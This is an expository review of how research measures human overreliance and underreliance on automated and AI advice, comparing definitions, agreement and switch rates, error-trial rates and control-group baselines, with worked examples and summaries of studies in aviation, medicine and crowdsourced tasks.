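# How studies measure overreliance on automated and AI advice

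## The parts of an aided decision and what counts as overreliance

Overreliance means following an automated aid when one should not, and underreliance means rejecting an aid when one should follow it. Parasuraman and Riley called these two failures misuse and disuse in their 1997 typology, cited in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025). The aid can be any automated system, alarm, algorithm or AI model that gives a person a recommendation or a warning, such as a cockpit monitor, prescribing software that flags a dangerous dose, a classifier that labels a hotel review as fake, or a chatbot that answers a question about a rash. Much of the early research came from aviation and healthcare.

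Hospitals, lenders and courts often leave the final decision to a person, assuming that the person will catch the aid's mistakes. Experiments give reason to doubt this. People often cannot tell right advice from wrong, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, so they accept some bad recommendations and override some good ones. Researchers have devised many measures of how often this happens. The measures differ largely because researchers disagree about what "should" means in the definition above.

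### Eight patterns

Suppose a doctor has to decide from an X-ray whether a vertebra is fractured. The decision has four parts: the true answer, which the experimenters know; the doctor's initial answer, given before seeing any advice; the aid's advice; and the doctor's final answer. Psychologists call this set-up a judge-advisor system. The doctor is the "judge", who may revise the initial answer after receiving the advice.

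The initial answer, the advice and the final answer are each either right or wrong. With 1 for right and 0 for wrong, in that order, every decision gets one of eight three-digit labels. In a decision labeled 100, the doctor was right at first, the aid was wrong, and the doctor's final answer was wrong. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) uses this notation to sort the diagnoses of more than 300 medical professionals.

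Research groups use different names for the eight patterns. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines overreliance broadly, as any failure to correct a wrong prediction. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) counts only people who were right at first. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) names each of the eight patterns separately.

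| Pattern | What happened | Vasconcelos and colleagues | Schemmer and colleagues | Campagner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Person and aid both right; person stays right | appropriate reliance | left out | beneficial reliance |
| 110 | Person and aid both right; person changes to a wrong answer | underreliance | left out | detrimental under-reliance |
| 101 | Person right, aid wrong; person stays right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
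| 100 | Person right, aid wrong; person ends up wrong | **overreliance** | **over-reliance** | **detrimental over-reliance** |
| 011 | Person wrong, aid right; person ends up right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| 010 | Person wrong, aid right; person stays wrong | underreliance | under-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| 001 | Person and aid both wrong; person finds the right answer | appropriate reliance | left out | beneficial under-reliance |
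| 000 | Person and aid both wrong; person stays wrong | **overreliance** | left out | detrimental reliance |

Everyone agrees about 100. The main dispute is over 000, where the aid is wrong but the person was wrong already.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person and the aid agree from the start, for two reasons. If all three answers are the same, nobody can observe whether the person relied on the aid or on their own judgment. And if the person abandons an answer that the aid has just confirmed, "reliance" seems the wrong word for what they did. Schemmer and colleagues add that it matters ethically whether the aid's advice led someone to give up a right answer or whether that person could not have solved the task anyway.

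Some would count 000 as overreliance because the person let an error through. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking the aid against the reward for a right answer. On that account, what the person believed beforehand matters little, because they skipped the check either way. The narrow definition, which counts only 100 trials, also misses the harm that can occur when an aid confirms a doctor's mistaken diagnosis, which may stop the doctor from taking a second look.

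Cabitza and colleagues ask clinicians to rate their confidence on a six-point scale before and after the advice, and they count a 000 trial as *appropriate* reliance if confidence fell. If a clinician repeats a wrong diagnosis with less confidence, the trial is therefore overreliance under one definition, excluded under another and appropriate reliance under theirs.

Campagner and colleagues call any switch from one's own answer to the aid's "over-reliance", and add an adjective to show whether the switch helped. "Beneficial over-reliance" in the last column therefore means a switch from a wrong answer to the aid's correct one. Most other authors would call the same 011 trial a success.

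The three digits also lose some information when a task has more than two options. With two options there is only one wrong answer, so a person and an aid that are both wrong must agree. With five options they can give different wrong answers, and 000 then covers both a person who keeps their own wrong answer and one who switches to the aid's.

Some definitions of over-reliance do not apply to individual trials. Schoeffer and colleagues describe it as overriding too few recommendations, which can only be judged across a series of decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues give a common definition, under which over-reliance is either adopting a wrong output or delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. The second part can apply even when the output is right.

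A deeper problem with judging people by single trials is that even the best available policy can lead to errors. Suppose an aid is right 99% of the time, its errors follow no pattern that anyone could spot, and the person alone does no better than a coin flip. That person should follow the aid every time, even though doing so will lead to an error in about one trial in a hundred. A definition based on outcomes counts each of those errors as overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues accept this reasoning for random errors, so they set those errors aside and focus on tasks where many of the aid's mistakes are systematic and a person has some chance of recognising them.

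### Sequential and concurrent designs

The first digit exists only if the experimenter collects an initial answer. In a sequential design, the person answers, sees the advice and may then revise. In a concurrent design, the person sees the task and the advice together and answers once. With this design, the researcher cannot tell 000 from 100 and has to use something like the broad definition.

Schoeffer and colleagues nonetheless prefer the concurrent design for their analysis. In many real decisions, people don't make an independent judgment before seeing the aid's advice, and a person who has already committed to an answer may anchor on it.

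### Automation bias, commission and omission

Older research on automation uses terms that only partly overlap with these patterns. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes Mosier and colleagues, who define automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on a series of experiments, defines errors of commission and omission. An error of commission happens when a person follows a wrong directive or warning without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. An error of omission happens when a person misses a problem because the aid failed to detect it.

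In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants made commission errors when they acted on a false alert, and omission errors when they overlooked a dangerous prescription because no alert had appeared. Commission errors fit fairly well into the eight patterns, as 100 or 000. Omission errors fit only if the absence of an alert counts as advice that nothing is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that authors often describe overreliance as errors of commission, and that label can make it easy to forget that harm can also occur when an aid gives no alert.

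### Reliance and trust

Reliance is behaviour, and an observer can count how often a person adopts the aid's answer. Trust is an attitude, roughly the belief that the aid will help one reach one's goals when things might go wrong. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. For example, Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI," on a seven-point scale.

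Trust and reliance don't always go together. A customer may distrust a bank adviser but still follow the advice because it seems the best option on offer, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular tip. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence can also affect what people do.

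In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire scores for reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425). The scores therefore account for about 18% of the variation in behaviour (r²), and the rest must come from other sources, including measurement noise.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI model. Half of the participants also saw which words had driven the model's prediction. Average trust was almost the same with these explanations (4.40) as without them (4.45). Yet participants who had started out wrong took the model's correct advice 39% of the time with explanations and 30% without. That difference only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), so the evidence for it is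 tentative, but a study that measured only trust through a questionnaire would have missed it.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing" interface designs, which push people to think for themselves, for example by making them wait for the AI's input. The designs reduced overreliance, but people tended to perform better with the systems they trusted and liked less.

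Researchers still use "trust" and "reliance" loosely. Some call reliance a "behavioral trust measure", so readers have to check whether a finding about "trust" came from a questionnaire or from people's decisions.

### Which measures researchers use

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed how recent experiments measure these things. They searched two databases for peer-reviewed work from 2018 onwards and, out of 729 search results, kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, overreliance or underreliance from people's behaviour. Most of the 22 date from 2023 to 2025. The commonest measures were these:

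| Measure | What it captures | Studies (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of final answers that are right | 16 |
| Overreliance | Acceptance of wrong advice | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | Of the trials where the person was first wrong and the aid right, the share on which the person changed to the right answer | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | Of the trials where the person was first right and the aid wrong, the share on which the person kept the right answer | 9 |
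| Underreliance | Rejection of right advice | 8 |
| Agreement rate | Share of all final answers that match the advice | 8 |
| Switch rate | Of the trials with initial disagreement, the share on which the person changed to the aid's answer | 8 |

The counts for accuracy, agreement and switching probably understate how common those measures are in the field, because Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that reported nothing else. The figure of 13 for overreliance doesn't show the disagreement about whether 000 counts as overreliance. The review's comparison of definitions lists 000 as over-reliance under the "traditional view", but the formula in its appendix counts only initially right answers that the person changed to wrong ones because of the advice. Raees and Papangelis classify ten studies as following the traditional view, ten as following Schemmer and colleagues, and the other two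 as using the scheme with names such as "beneficial over-reliance".

Of the 22 studies, 20 used a sequential design and four used a concurrent one; some used both. Ten included tasks with more than two categories, where the ambiguity in 000 can arise.

The participants are a bigger worry. In 20 of the 22 studies they were lay people or crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. The samples were fairly large, averaging about 309 people, but nearly half of the studies set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. The participants also had little at stake. Those in the hotel-review study earned a fixed payment plus 12 cents for each right answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that overreliance fell as the payment for accuracy rose, which suggests that rates measured in low-paid online tasks may not apply in a hospital ward.

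Some studies do examine professionals. Campagner and colleagues analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians, and Cabitza and colleagues found that disuse was more common than misuse in the six diagnostic settings they pooled. But these studies were also simulations, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

### Ana and Ben

An invented example lets us compare the measures on the same data. Ana and Ben each complete 100 trials of a two-choice task in a sequential design. For both, the aid is right on 80 trials and wrong on 20. Neither ever changes an answer that matches the aid's advice, so patterns 110 and 001 do not occur.

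| Pattern (initial, aid, final) | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 64 | 40 |
| 011 | 8 | 24 |
| 010 | 8 | 16 |
| 101 | 8 | 8 |
| 100 | 8 | 2 |
| 000 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Ana's initial answers are right on 80 trials, so she is as accurate as the aid. Ben's are right on 50, which is no better than guessing. Which of the two overrelies more?

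## Agreement rates and switch rates

The two simplest measures, the agreement rate and the switch rate, rank Ana and Ben in opposite orders. As formulas:

agreement rate = final answers that match the advice ÷ all trials

switch rate = changes to the aid's answer ÷ trials with initial disagreement

Ana's final answer matches the advice in patterns 111, 011, 100 and 000, which cover 64 + 8 + 8 + 4 = 84 of her 100 trials, so her agreement rate is 84%. Ben's is 40 + 24 + 2 + 10 = 76%. The switch rate counts only trials where the person's first answer differed from the advice, which are patterns 011, 010, 101 and 100. Ana switched to the aid's answer on 16 of 32 such trials (50%), and Ben on 26 of 50 (52%). Ana therefore has the higher agreement rate even though Ben switches slightly more often when he initially disagrees with the aid.

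### Agreement without reliance

Much of Ana's agreement with the aid comes from her own skill. She and it are each right on 80% of trials, so they would often give the same answer even if she never looked at the advice.

How often would two judges agree by themselves? Take a two-choice task on which the person is right with probability *p* and the aid with probability *a*, and suppose that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one tells us nothing about the other. They agree when both are right, which has probability *pa*, and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*). Therefore:

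expected agreement = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)

For Ana this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%, and for Ben it is 0.40 + 0.10 = 50%. In the example, their initial answers match the advice at exactly these rates. Seeing the advice raised Ana's agreement by 16 percentage points and Ben's by 26.

Each extra point of accuracy in the person adds 2*a* − 1 points to the expected agreement, or 0.6 points when the aid is right 80% of the time. Skilled people therefore agree more often than unskilled people with any aid that is right more than half the time, even if they all ignore it. With more than two options, the person and the aid can both be wrong and still disagree. If there are *k* options and wrong answers are spread evenly over the incorrect ones, the second term, the chance that both give the same wrong answer, shrinks to (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) ÷ (*k* − 1).

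Independence is a generous assumption, because people and aids tend to stumble over the same hard cases. To see how much this matters, it helps to link the two rates. If people never abandon an answer that the aid has confirmed, which is close to what experimenters observe, then:

agreement rate = initial agreement + (1 − initial agreement) × switch rate

Ana's agreement rate is 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.84. If a study reports the agreement rate and the switch rate but not the initial agreement, a reader can estimate the initial agreement from those two rates. The estimate is rough because published rates are usually averages over people.

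Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AI models. Each person judged 50 cases in one of three tasks: predicting whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want a second date. Every model was right on 70% of the cases, and people's initial answers were right on about 64%. In the reoffending task, people with one adviser had an agreement rate of 80% and a switch rate of 33%, which implies that they agreed with the model on about 70% of cases before seeing its advice. Independent judges with those accuracies would agree on 56% of cases, but the extra overlap isn't surprising because the person and the model were reading the same profile.

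In the same task, agreement with the majority of the panel rose from 80% with one adviser to 85% with five, a statistically significant difference. Switching rose from 33% to 40%, which was not significant, and Tsuchiya and Baba decline to interpret the higher agreement as more reliance. The equation partly supports their caution, since it implies that initial agreement was about 70% with one adviser and 75% with five. That difference is enough to account for roughly three of the five points. A majority vote reduces the effect of any single model's oddities, which may bring it closer to what people would think without advice.

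But the data don't show that switching stayed the same, either. Each group had fewer than 30 people, and individual switch rates varied widely. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95% interval from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 20.

### Early studies of human-AI decisions

Researchers were already using the two measures together in 2019, and at first they called what they measured trust. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 online workers to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. Workers made a prediction, saw the model's and could then revise their own. Some had read that the model was right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, while others had read nothing about its accuracy. Because everyone saw the same cases and model predictions,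 random assignment made workers' own judgments overlap with the model's about equally across groups, so this overlap could not explain a difference between groups.

Stated accuracy affected switching more than agreement. In the first half of the experiment, it explained 6.1% of the variation in workers' switch rates and 3.6% of the variation in their agreement rates. Workers then learned that the model had been right on 80% of the cases so far, and in the second half the figures fell to 1.4% for switching and 0.7% for agreement. Yin and colleagues compared the groups pair by pair in that half and found five significant differences in switching and none in agreement.

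This is partly because, as the equation above shows, a change in switching affects agreement only on the trials where the person and the aid disagree. If Ana's switch rate rose by ten points, her agreement rate would rise by only 3.2 points. People also differ in their own skill, which adds variation to agreement that is unrelated to the experiment.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) called switching "a stricter measure of trust" because it requires a deliberate change. In their first experiment, 72 people predicted incomes from census records. People alone were right on 65% of trials and the AI on 75%. People switched more often when they saw the AI's confidence score, mainly when it was above 80%. Their final accuracy did not improve, possibly because they also did badly on the cases where the AI was unsure.

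Zhang and colleagues then compared three groups, who saw the AI's prediction alone, with its confidence score, or with an explanation. The groups differed significantly in switching (p = 0.028) but not in agreement (p = 0.537), so a study that measured only agreement would have found no significant difference between the displays. Each group had only nine people, so both results are weak evidence.

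Half the participants in the first experiment had to decide whether to hand each case over to the AI without seeing its prediction. Their "switch percentage" was the share of all trials they handed over, including those where the AI's prediction matched their own answer. Ordinary switch rates exclude those trials, so the two figures are not comparable.

By 2021, researchers were using the same measures for reliance. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) studied how people judge a model when nobody tells them how accurate it is. In the first experiment, 301 participants started with 20 speed-dating cases on which most people feel sure of their answer. The model's predictions matched the majority view on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group, but its accuracy was 70% in every group. Participants then judged ten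 harder cases, for which everyone saw the same model predictions.

People followed the model more on the harder cases if it had matched the majority view on all the earlier ones. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was 0.49 standard deviations for switching and 0.34 for agreement. Participants seem to have treated the model's agreement with them as a sign of quality, and they followed it more even where it was wrong. When Lu and Yin told people in a second experiment how accurate the model had been on the first 20 cases, earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect.

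### Weaknesses of the switch rate

Dropping the trials where the person initially agreed with the aid removes the overlap, but it leaves a selected set of trials that differs from person to person. The aid is right on 80% of trials for both Ana and Ben. Because Ana is usually right herself, the aid is right on only 16 of her 32 disagreements with it, compared with 40 of Ben's 50. Ben therefore has far more reason to switch, so their nearly equal switch rates reflect quite different behaviour.

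The same selection appears in real data. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on topics ranging from skin cancer to fake news. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, but in only about 62% of the roughly one-third where people disagreed with it. Berger and colleagues estimate that people adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong, which gives an overall switch rate of about 29%.

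Selection also complicates comparisons over time. Training that improves people's initial answers changes which trials count toward the switch rate. The rate may then fall because the aid is wrong in a larger share of the disagreements, even if people are just as willing to listen to it.

The denominator can also be very small. Someone with Ana's skill who does ten trials will disagree with the aid on about three, and with three disagreements the switch rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A person who never disagrees has no switch rate, so the analysis leaves out the people whose judgment most resembles the aid's. This is presumably why, in Lu and Yin's first experiment, the test of switching on cases where the model was right includes three fewer people than the test on all ten cases.

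The way a study averages switch rates matters when some people rarely disagree with the aid. Suppose one person disagrees once and switches, while another disagrees 19 times and switches twice. The average of their two switch rates is 55%, but pooling their trials gives 3 switches in 20 disagreements, or 15%. Averaging the rates weights both people equally, so the first person's single trial counts as much as the other's 19. Pooling gives more weight to people who disagree often.

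With more than two options, people can also move to a third answer. A doctor who first suspects bronchitis may reconsider after the aid suggests pneumonia and settle on asthma. The advice changed the decision, but the formula counts this trial as a failure to switch, and the agreement rate doesn't capture the change either.

Finally, some people would have changed their answer even without the advice, because they had misread the question, guessed, or noticed something on a second look. In a two-choice task, a person who first disagrees with the aid can only change to the aid's answer, so these changes look like reliance. With four options, some of these changes are to other answers, so the switch rate includes fewer of them.

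### A control group that gets no advice

A control group can show how often people switch to the aid's answer without having seen it. Its members do the same tasks and answer twice, with the same wait in between as the other participants, but never see any advice. The researcher takes the trials where a member's first answer differed from the advice they would have received, and counts how often the second answer matched that advice.

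Suppose people like Ben do this on 10% of those trials. Subtracting 10 from his switch rate of 52% leaves 42 points that the advice could have caused. The 10% who would have moved anyway were never available to be persuaded, so we can also express the effect as a share of the remaining 90%:

corrected switch rate = (*s* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

Here *s* is the switch rate with advice and *c* is the rate in the control group. For Ben the result is 0.42 ÷ 0.90, or about 47%. This version assumes that everyone who would have switched to the aid's answer without advice also switches when the aid recommends it.

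The comparison has to use the disagreement trials, because a general rate of changed answers could mislead. On a second look, people may correct mistakes more often than they change right answers to wrong ones. If so, they will switch to the aid's answer unprompted more often when the aid is right. The control group also gives a better baseline for the agreement rate than the formula for independent judges, because its answers reflect any errors that people and the aid tend to share.

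Experiments that compare two groups who both receive advice don't need to correct for unprompted changes if these are equally common in both groups. That is a reasonable assumption for Yin and colleagues, whose groups differed only in what they had read about the model and what they were paid. It is harder to defend when one group gets more time to think.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether an AI assistant should adapt to how much its user trusts it. Each participant worked through 30 problems. Laypeople answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for a described patient. On each problem, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, revised their answer if they wished, and then learned the right answer. After every problem, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

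In a preliminary study with 30 people in each of two science settings and 20 doctors, participants switched more often on the next problem when their trust was higher, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.95. These correlations use the average switch rate at each level of trust, which hides the variation between single decisions. This helps explain why they are so much higher than the correlation of 0.425 between questionnaire scores and behaviour described earlier. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

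Srinivasan and Thomason then had the assistant add an explanation supporting its answer whenever trust was 4 or below. In those cases, people failed to adopt correct advice 13 to 31% less often, depending on the setting, and their accuracy rose by 10 to 19%. Giving explanations on every problem did not produce similar gains and made the doctors less accurate. When trust was above 8, the assistant instead gave reasons why it might be wrong, and people accepted wrong advice 10 to 23% less often.

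Most of these results pool trials across participants, because some participants had very few disagreements at the relevant level of trust. To account for this, the researchers tested for significance by resampling whole participants rather than single trials, so that one person's many similar decisions didn't count as independent evidence.

A more serious complication is that participants get a second look at the question. Those who received a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer. Some may have used the time to work out the right answer themselves, and where the AI was right, that counts as a switch. A further experiment partly tests this. With low-trust users, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did little to improve their decisions, which suggests that waiting alone was not the main cause. But that wait was shorter and came before the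 advice. With high-trust users, a ten-second pause after the advice reduced inappropriate reliance, even though the screen showed no new information. A control group with the same waits and no advice would show how much of each effect came from having more time.

### Following at the same rate with different results

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used both measures to study people who overrate their own ability. The 249 participants answered logical reasoning questions with four options, in two batches of six. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each batch. On average, people agreed with it 66.5% of the time and switched in 45.3% of disagreements. Their final accuracy was 56.9%, so they would have done better by following the AI every time.

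These participants agreed with their aid less often than Tsuchiya and Baba's did in the reoffending task with one adviser (66.5% against 80%), but they switched more often (45% against 33%). By the earlier equation, they seem to have initially agreed with the AI on only about 39% of questions, as one would expect for hard questions with four options. Agreement rates from such different tasks are weak evidence of which group relied more.

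After each batch, participants estimated how many of their six final answers were right. He and colleagues divided them into three groups according to how they judged the first batch:

| | Underestimated their score | Judged it correctly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 70% | 69% | 59% |
| Switch rate | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on the AI. Overconfidence may well have that effect, but the grouping makes it hard to tell. Someone who rejects good advice scores lower, which makes their estimate more likely to be too high. Underreliance could therefore put people in the "overestimated" group whatever they thought of their abilities beforehand.

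The other two groups followed the AI about equally often by either measure, yet their accuracy differed by 11 points. Similarly, after a tutorial showed participants their mistakes, agreement among those who had underestimated themselves went from 68% to 70% and switching from 47% to 48%, while accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. Part of that fall was probably regression to the mean, since people with a lucky first batch were more likely to land in this group. Both rates can stay nearly constant while accuracy falls because neither formula takes account of whether the advice was right.

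## Errors on trials where the aid is wrong

To find out how often people follow bad advice, researchers can look only at aid-error trials, those on which the aid is wrong:

error-trial rate = final answers that match the wrong advice ÷ aid-error trials

Ana's aid is wrong on 20 trials. Her final answer matches its advice on 12 of them (patterns 100 and 000), so her rate is 60%. Ben's rate is also 60% (12 of 20). The measure follows the broad definition of overreliance and needs no initial answer, so it also works in concurrent designs.

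In a two-choice task, the rate at which people follow wrong advice is the same as their error rate on trials where the advice is wrong. With more options, this rate misses cases where wrong advice leads someone to a different wrong answer, so some studies instead report how often people are right when the advice is wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each listing came with a verdict from an AI model, which was wrong on a quarter of the listings. Participants followed the wrong verdicts 56 to 65% of the time, depending on how much detail they saw behind the verdict.

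A person who ignored the model and flipped a coin would match its wrong verdicts half the time, so a high match rate doesn't necessarily mean a lot of overreliance. Mishra and colleagues collected no initial answers and had no group without AI, so nobody can tell how many of these errors the AI caused. They did assign people to displays at random, so the displays can be compared. Participants who saw only the overall verdict followed it on 58% of the trials where it was wrong, compared with 64% for those who also saw what the model concluded from the photos alone and from the specifications alone (p = 0.04).

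### Subtracting the errors people make anyway

Before seeing any advice, Ana was wrong on 4 of the 20 aid-error trials (20%) and Ben on 10 (50%). Both scored 60% after seeing it, so the advice added 40 percentage points to Ana's error rate and 10 to Ben's. The 60% score doesn't show this difference because it also counts errors they would have made without the aid, which account for most of Ben's.

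The subtraction gives a net figure. Final errors on these trials come from patterns 100 and 000, and initial errors from 000 and 001. Subtracting one from the other cancels 000:

added errors = (100 + 000) − (000 + 001) = 100 − 001

The result is the number of right answers lost minus the number people corrected. Ana and Ben have no 001 trials, so nothing offsets their losses. In a real study, wrong advice sometimes prompts a person to look again and find the right answer. A small net change can therefore mean either that the advice had little effect or that it harmed some decisions and helped others.

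*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, used readers' own first answers as the baseline. Accuracy fell by 4.8 points after wrong AI feedback (9.6 points among students) and rose by 13.4 points after correct feedback.

### A comparison group without the aid

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that measuring reliance requires comparison with "uninfluenced human decisions". If a study collects no initial answers, a randomly assigned control group can supply this baseline, as it can for the switch rate, but here its members need to answer only once. The difference between the two groups' error rates on trials where the aid is wrong estimates how much the advice increased errors.

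The classic example is a flight simulation in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Skitka's report to NASA describes the simulation in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Over eight short flights, they had to respond to 100 events by pressing a button. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to press. They knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

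The aid gave no prompt on six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). The events were evidently easy to notice, so having the aid accounts for almost all of the misses. Skitka's report also gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but missing 2.44 out of six means an accuracy of 59%. Aviation Today, a trade publication, gave a miss rate of 41% in its account of the published article, which matches the lower figure.

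In six other events, the aid told students to do something that the gauges or map contradicted. They obeyed an average of 3.92 times (65%). Only one student never obeyed, and 23% obeyed all six times. The unaided group received no directives, so it offers no direct comparison. But a student without the aid would have had little reason to respond to, for example, a gauge that was reading normally, so the baseline error rate was probably close to zero.

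In the study by Skitka and colleagues, students with the aid did better overall than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68. The aid's help on the 88 ordinary events outweighed its harm on the other 12. Skitka and colleagues write in their abstract that participants without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true of the six events the aid missed but not of overall performance. An error-trial rate measures only the harm, so it cannot show whether people would be better off without the aid.

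*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) applied the same idea to diagnosis. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. For each consultation, a computer randomly determined whether the doctor could see an AI assistant's suggestions. The assistant ran even when its suggestions were hidden, so the researchers knew what it would have advised.

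When the assistant was wrong and doctors could see its suggestions, their first diagnosis matched its mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). This also happened in 19 of 47 consultations (40%) when the suggestions were hidden, so most of the apparent overreliance was present without any advice. The gap was 17 points (95% interval −3 to 37) after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. With about 50 error trials in each condition, a real effect of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

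The hidden condition is also an imperfect baseline. The assistant worked from the live conversation, so a doctor who pursued a mistaken idea may have led it to the same wrong diagnosis. When the suggestions were visible, they could also change what the doctor asked. The two sets of error trials may therefore differ in more than whether the doctor saw the advice. The comparison is still much more informative than the 57% figure alone.

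### Aid errors often fall on hard items

Doctors matched the hidden mistakes so often partly because people and AI make some of the same errors, which also inflates agreement rates. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Everyone completed sets of 20 items with and without AI help, in varying order. The AI was wrong on four items in each set.

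Without seeing the AI's answers, tutors were wrong on 52% of the items the AI got wrong and 25% of the items it got right. For the online participants, the figures were 54% and 22%. Chen and colleagues list the 52% and 54% in their table of over-reliance rates, although these people had no advice to rely on.

When participants saw the AI's answer, tutors made errors on 66% of the items the AI got wrong, and online participants on 76%. The wrong advice raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for online participants. The two groups were almost equally accurate on these items without AI, so differences in skill probably don't explain why online participants made more errors when they saw its answer.

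Comparing the same people's error rates under right and wrong advice can mislead if the items differ in difficulty. When tutors could see the AI's answer, they were wrong on 66% of the items where it was wrong and 21% of those where it was right, a gap of 45 points. But the gap was already 26 points when they worked without AI, because the items the AI got wrong were harder. Some of the AI's errors may also have been debatable, since the experts who set the right answers had to settle disagreements among themselves.

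Berger and colleagues found a similar overlap in the ten datasets described earlier. When one unaided person had correctly disagreed with a wrong AI answer, a second unaided person still gave the AI's answer 53% of the time. Their estimates imply that advice lowered people's accuracy by only about 5 points across all the cases where the AI was wrong.

The table compares the studies that report error rates both with and without the aid.

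| Study | Error | With the aid | Without it | Added by the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Missing an event the aid did not announce | 41% | 3% | 38 points |
| Chen and colleagues, tutors | Giving the AI's wrong answer | 66% | 52% | 14 points |
| Chen and colleagues, online participants | Giving the AI's wrong answer | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Giving the AI's wrong diagnosis | 57% | 40% | 17 points (not significant) |

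The students in the flight simulation had the lowest error rate with the aid, but by far the largest increase over working without it. They could have avoided nearly every error by looking at the gauges, whereas the doctors and tutors had no infallible source to check.

### When the comparison group gets good advice

Some studies compare people who receive wrong advice with people who receive right advice. This answers a different question, because the difference includes the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice. Ana's final answers are right on 90% of the trials where the aid is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. Ben's figures are 80% and 40%. The gaps, 50 and 40 points, look alike, but their initial answers show how different they are:

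| | Right before advice (in either case) | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 10 points | 40 points | 50 points |
| Ben | 50% | 30 points | 10 points | 40 points |

Most of Ben's gap comes from how much good advice helps him.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with this design in Pakistan. The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The other half received the original, error-free recommendations.

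Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor belonged to scored the answers for diagnostic reasoning. Doctors given the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. The adjusted differences were 14.0 and 18.3 points, both highly significant.

The trial is good evidence that doctors do worse with flawed advice than with sound advice, even after training. Both groups worked on the same cases, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the result. But no group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether doctors did worse with flawed recommendations than they would have done alone. They may have missed some of these diagnoses anyway, and the control group may have done better because the AI gave it the correct answers.

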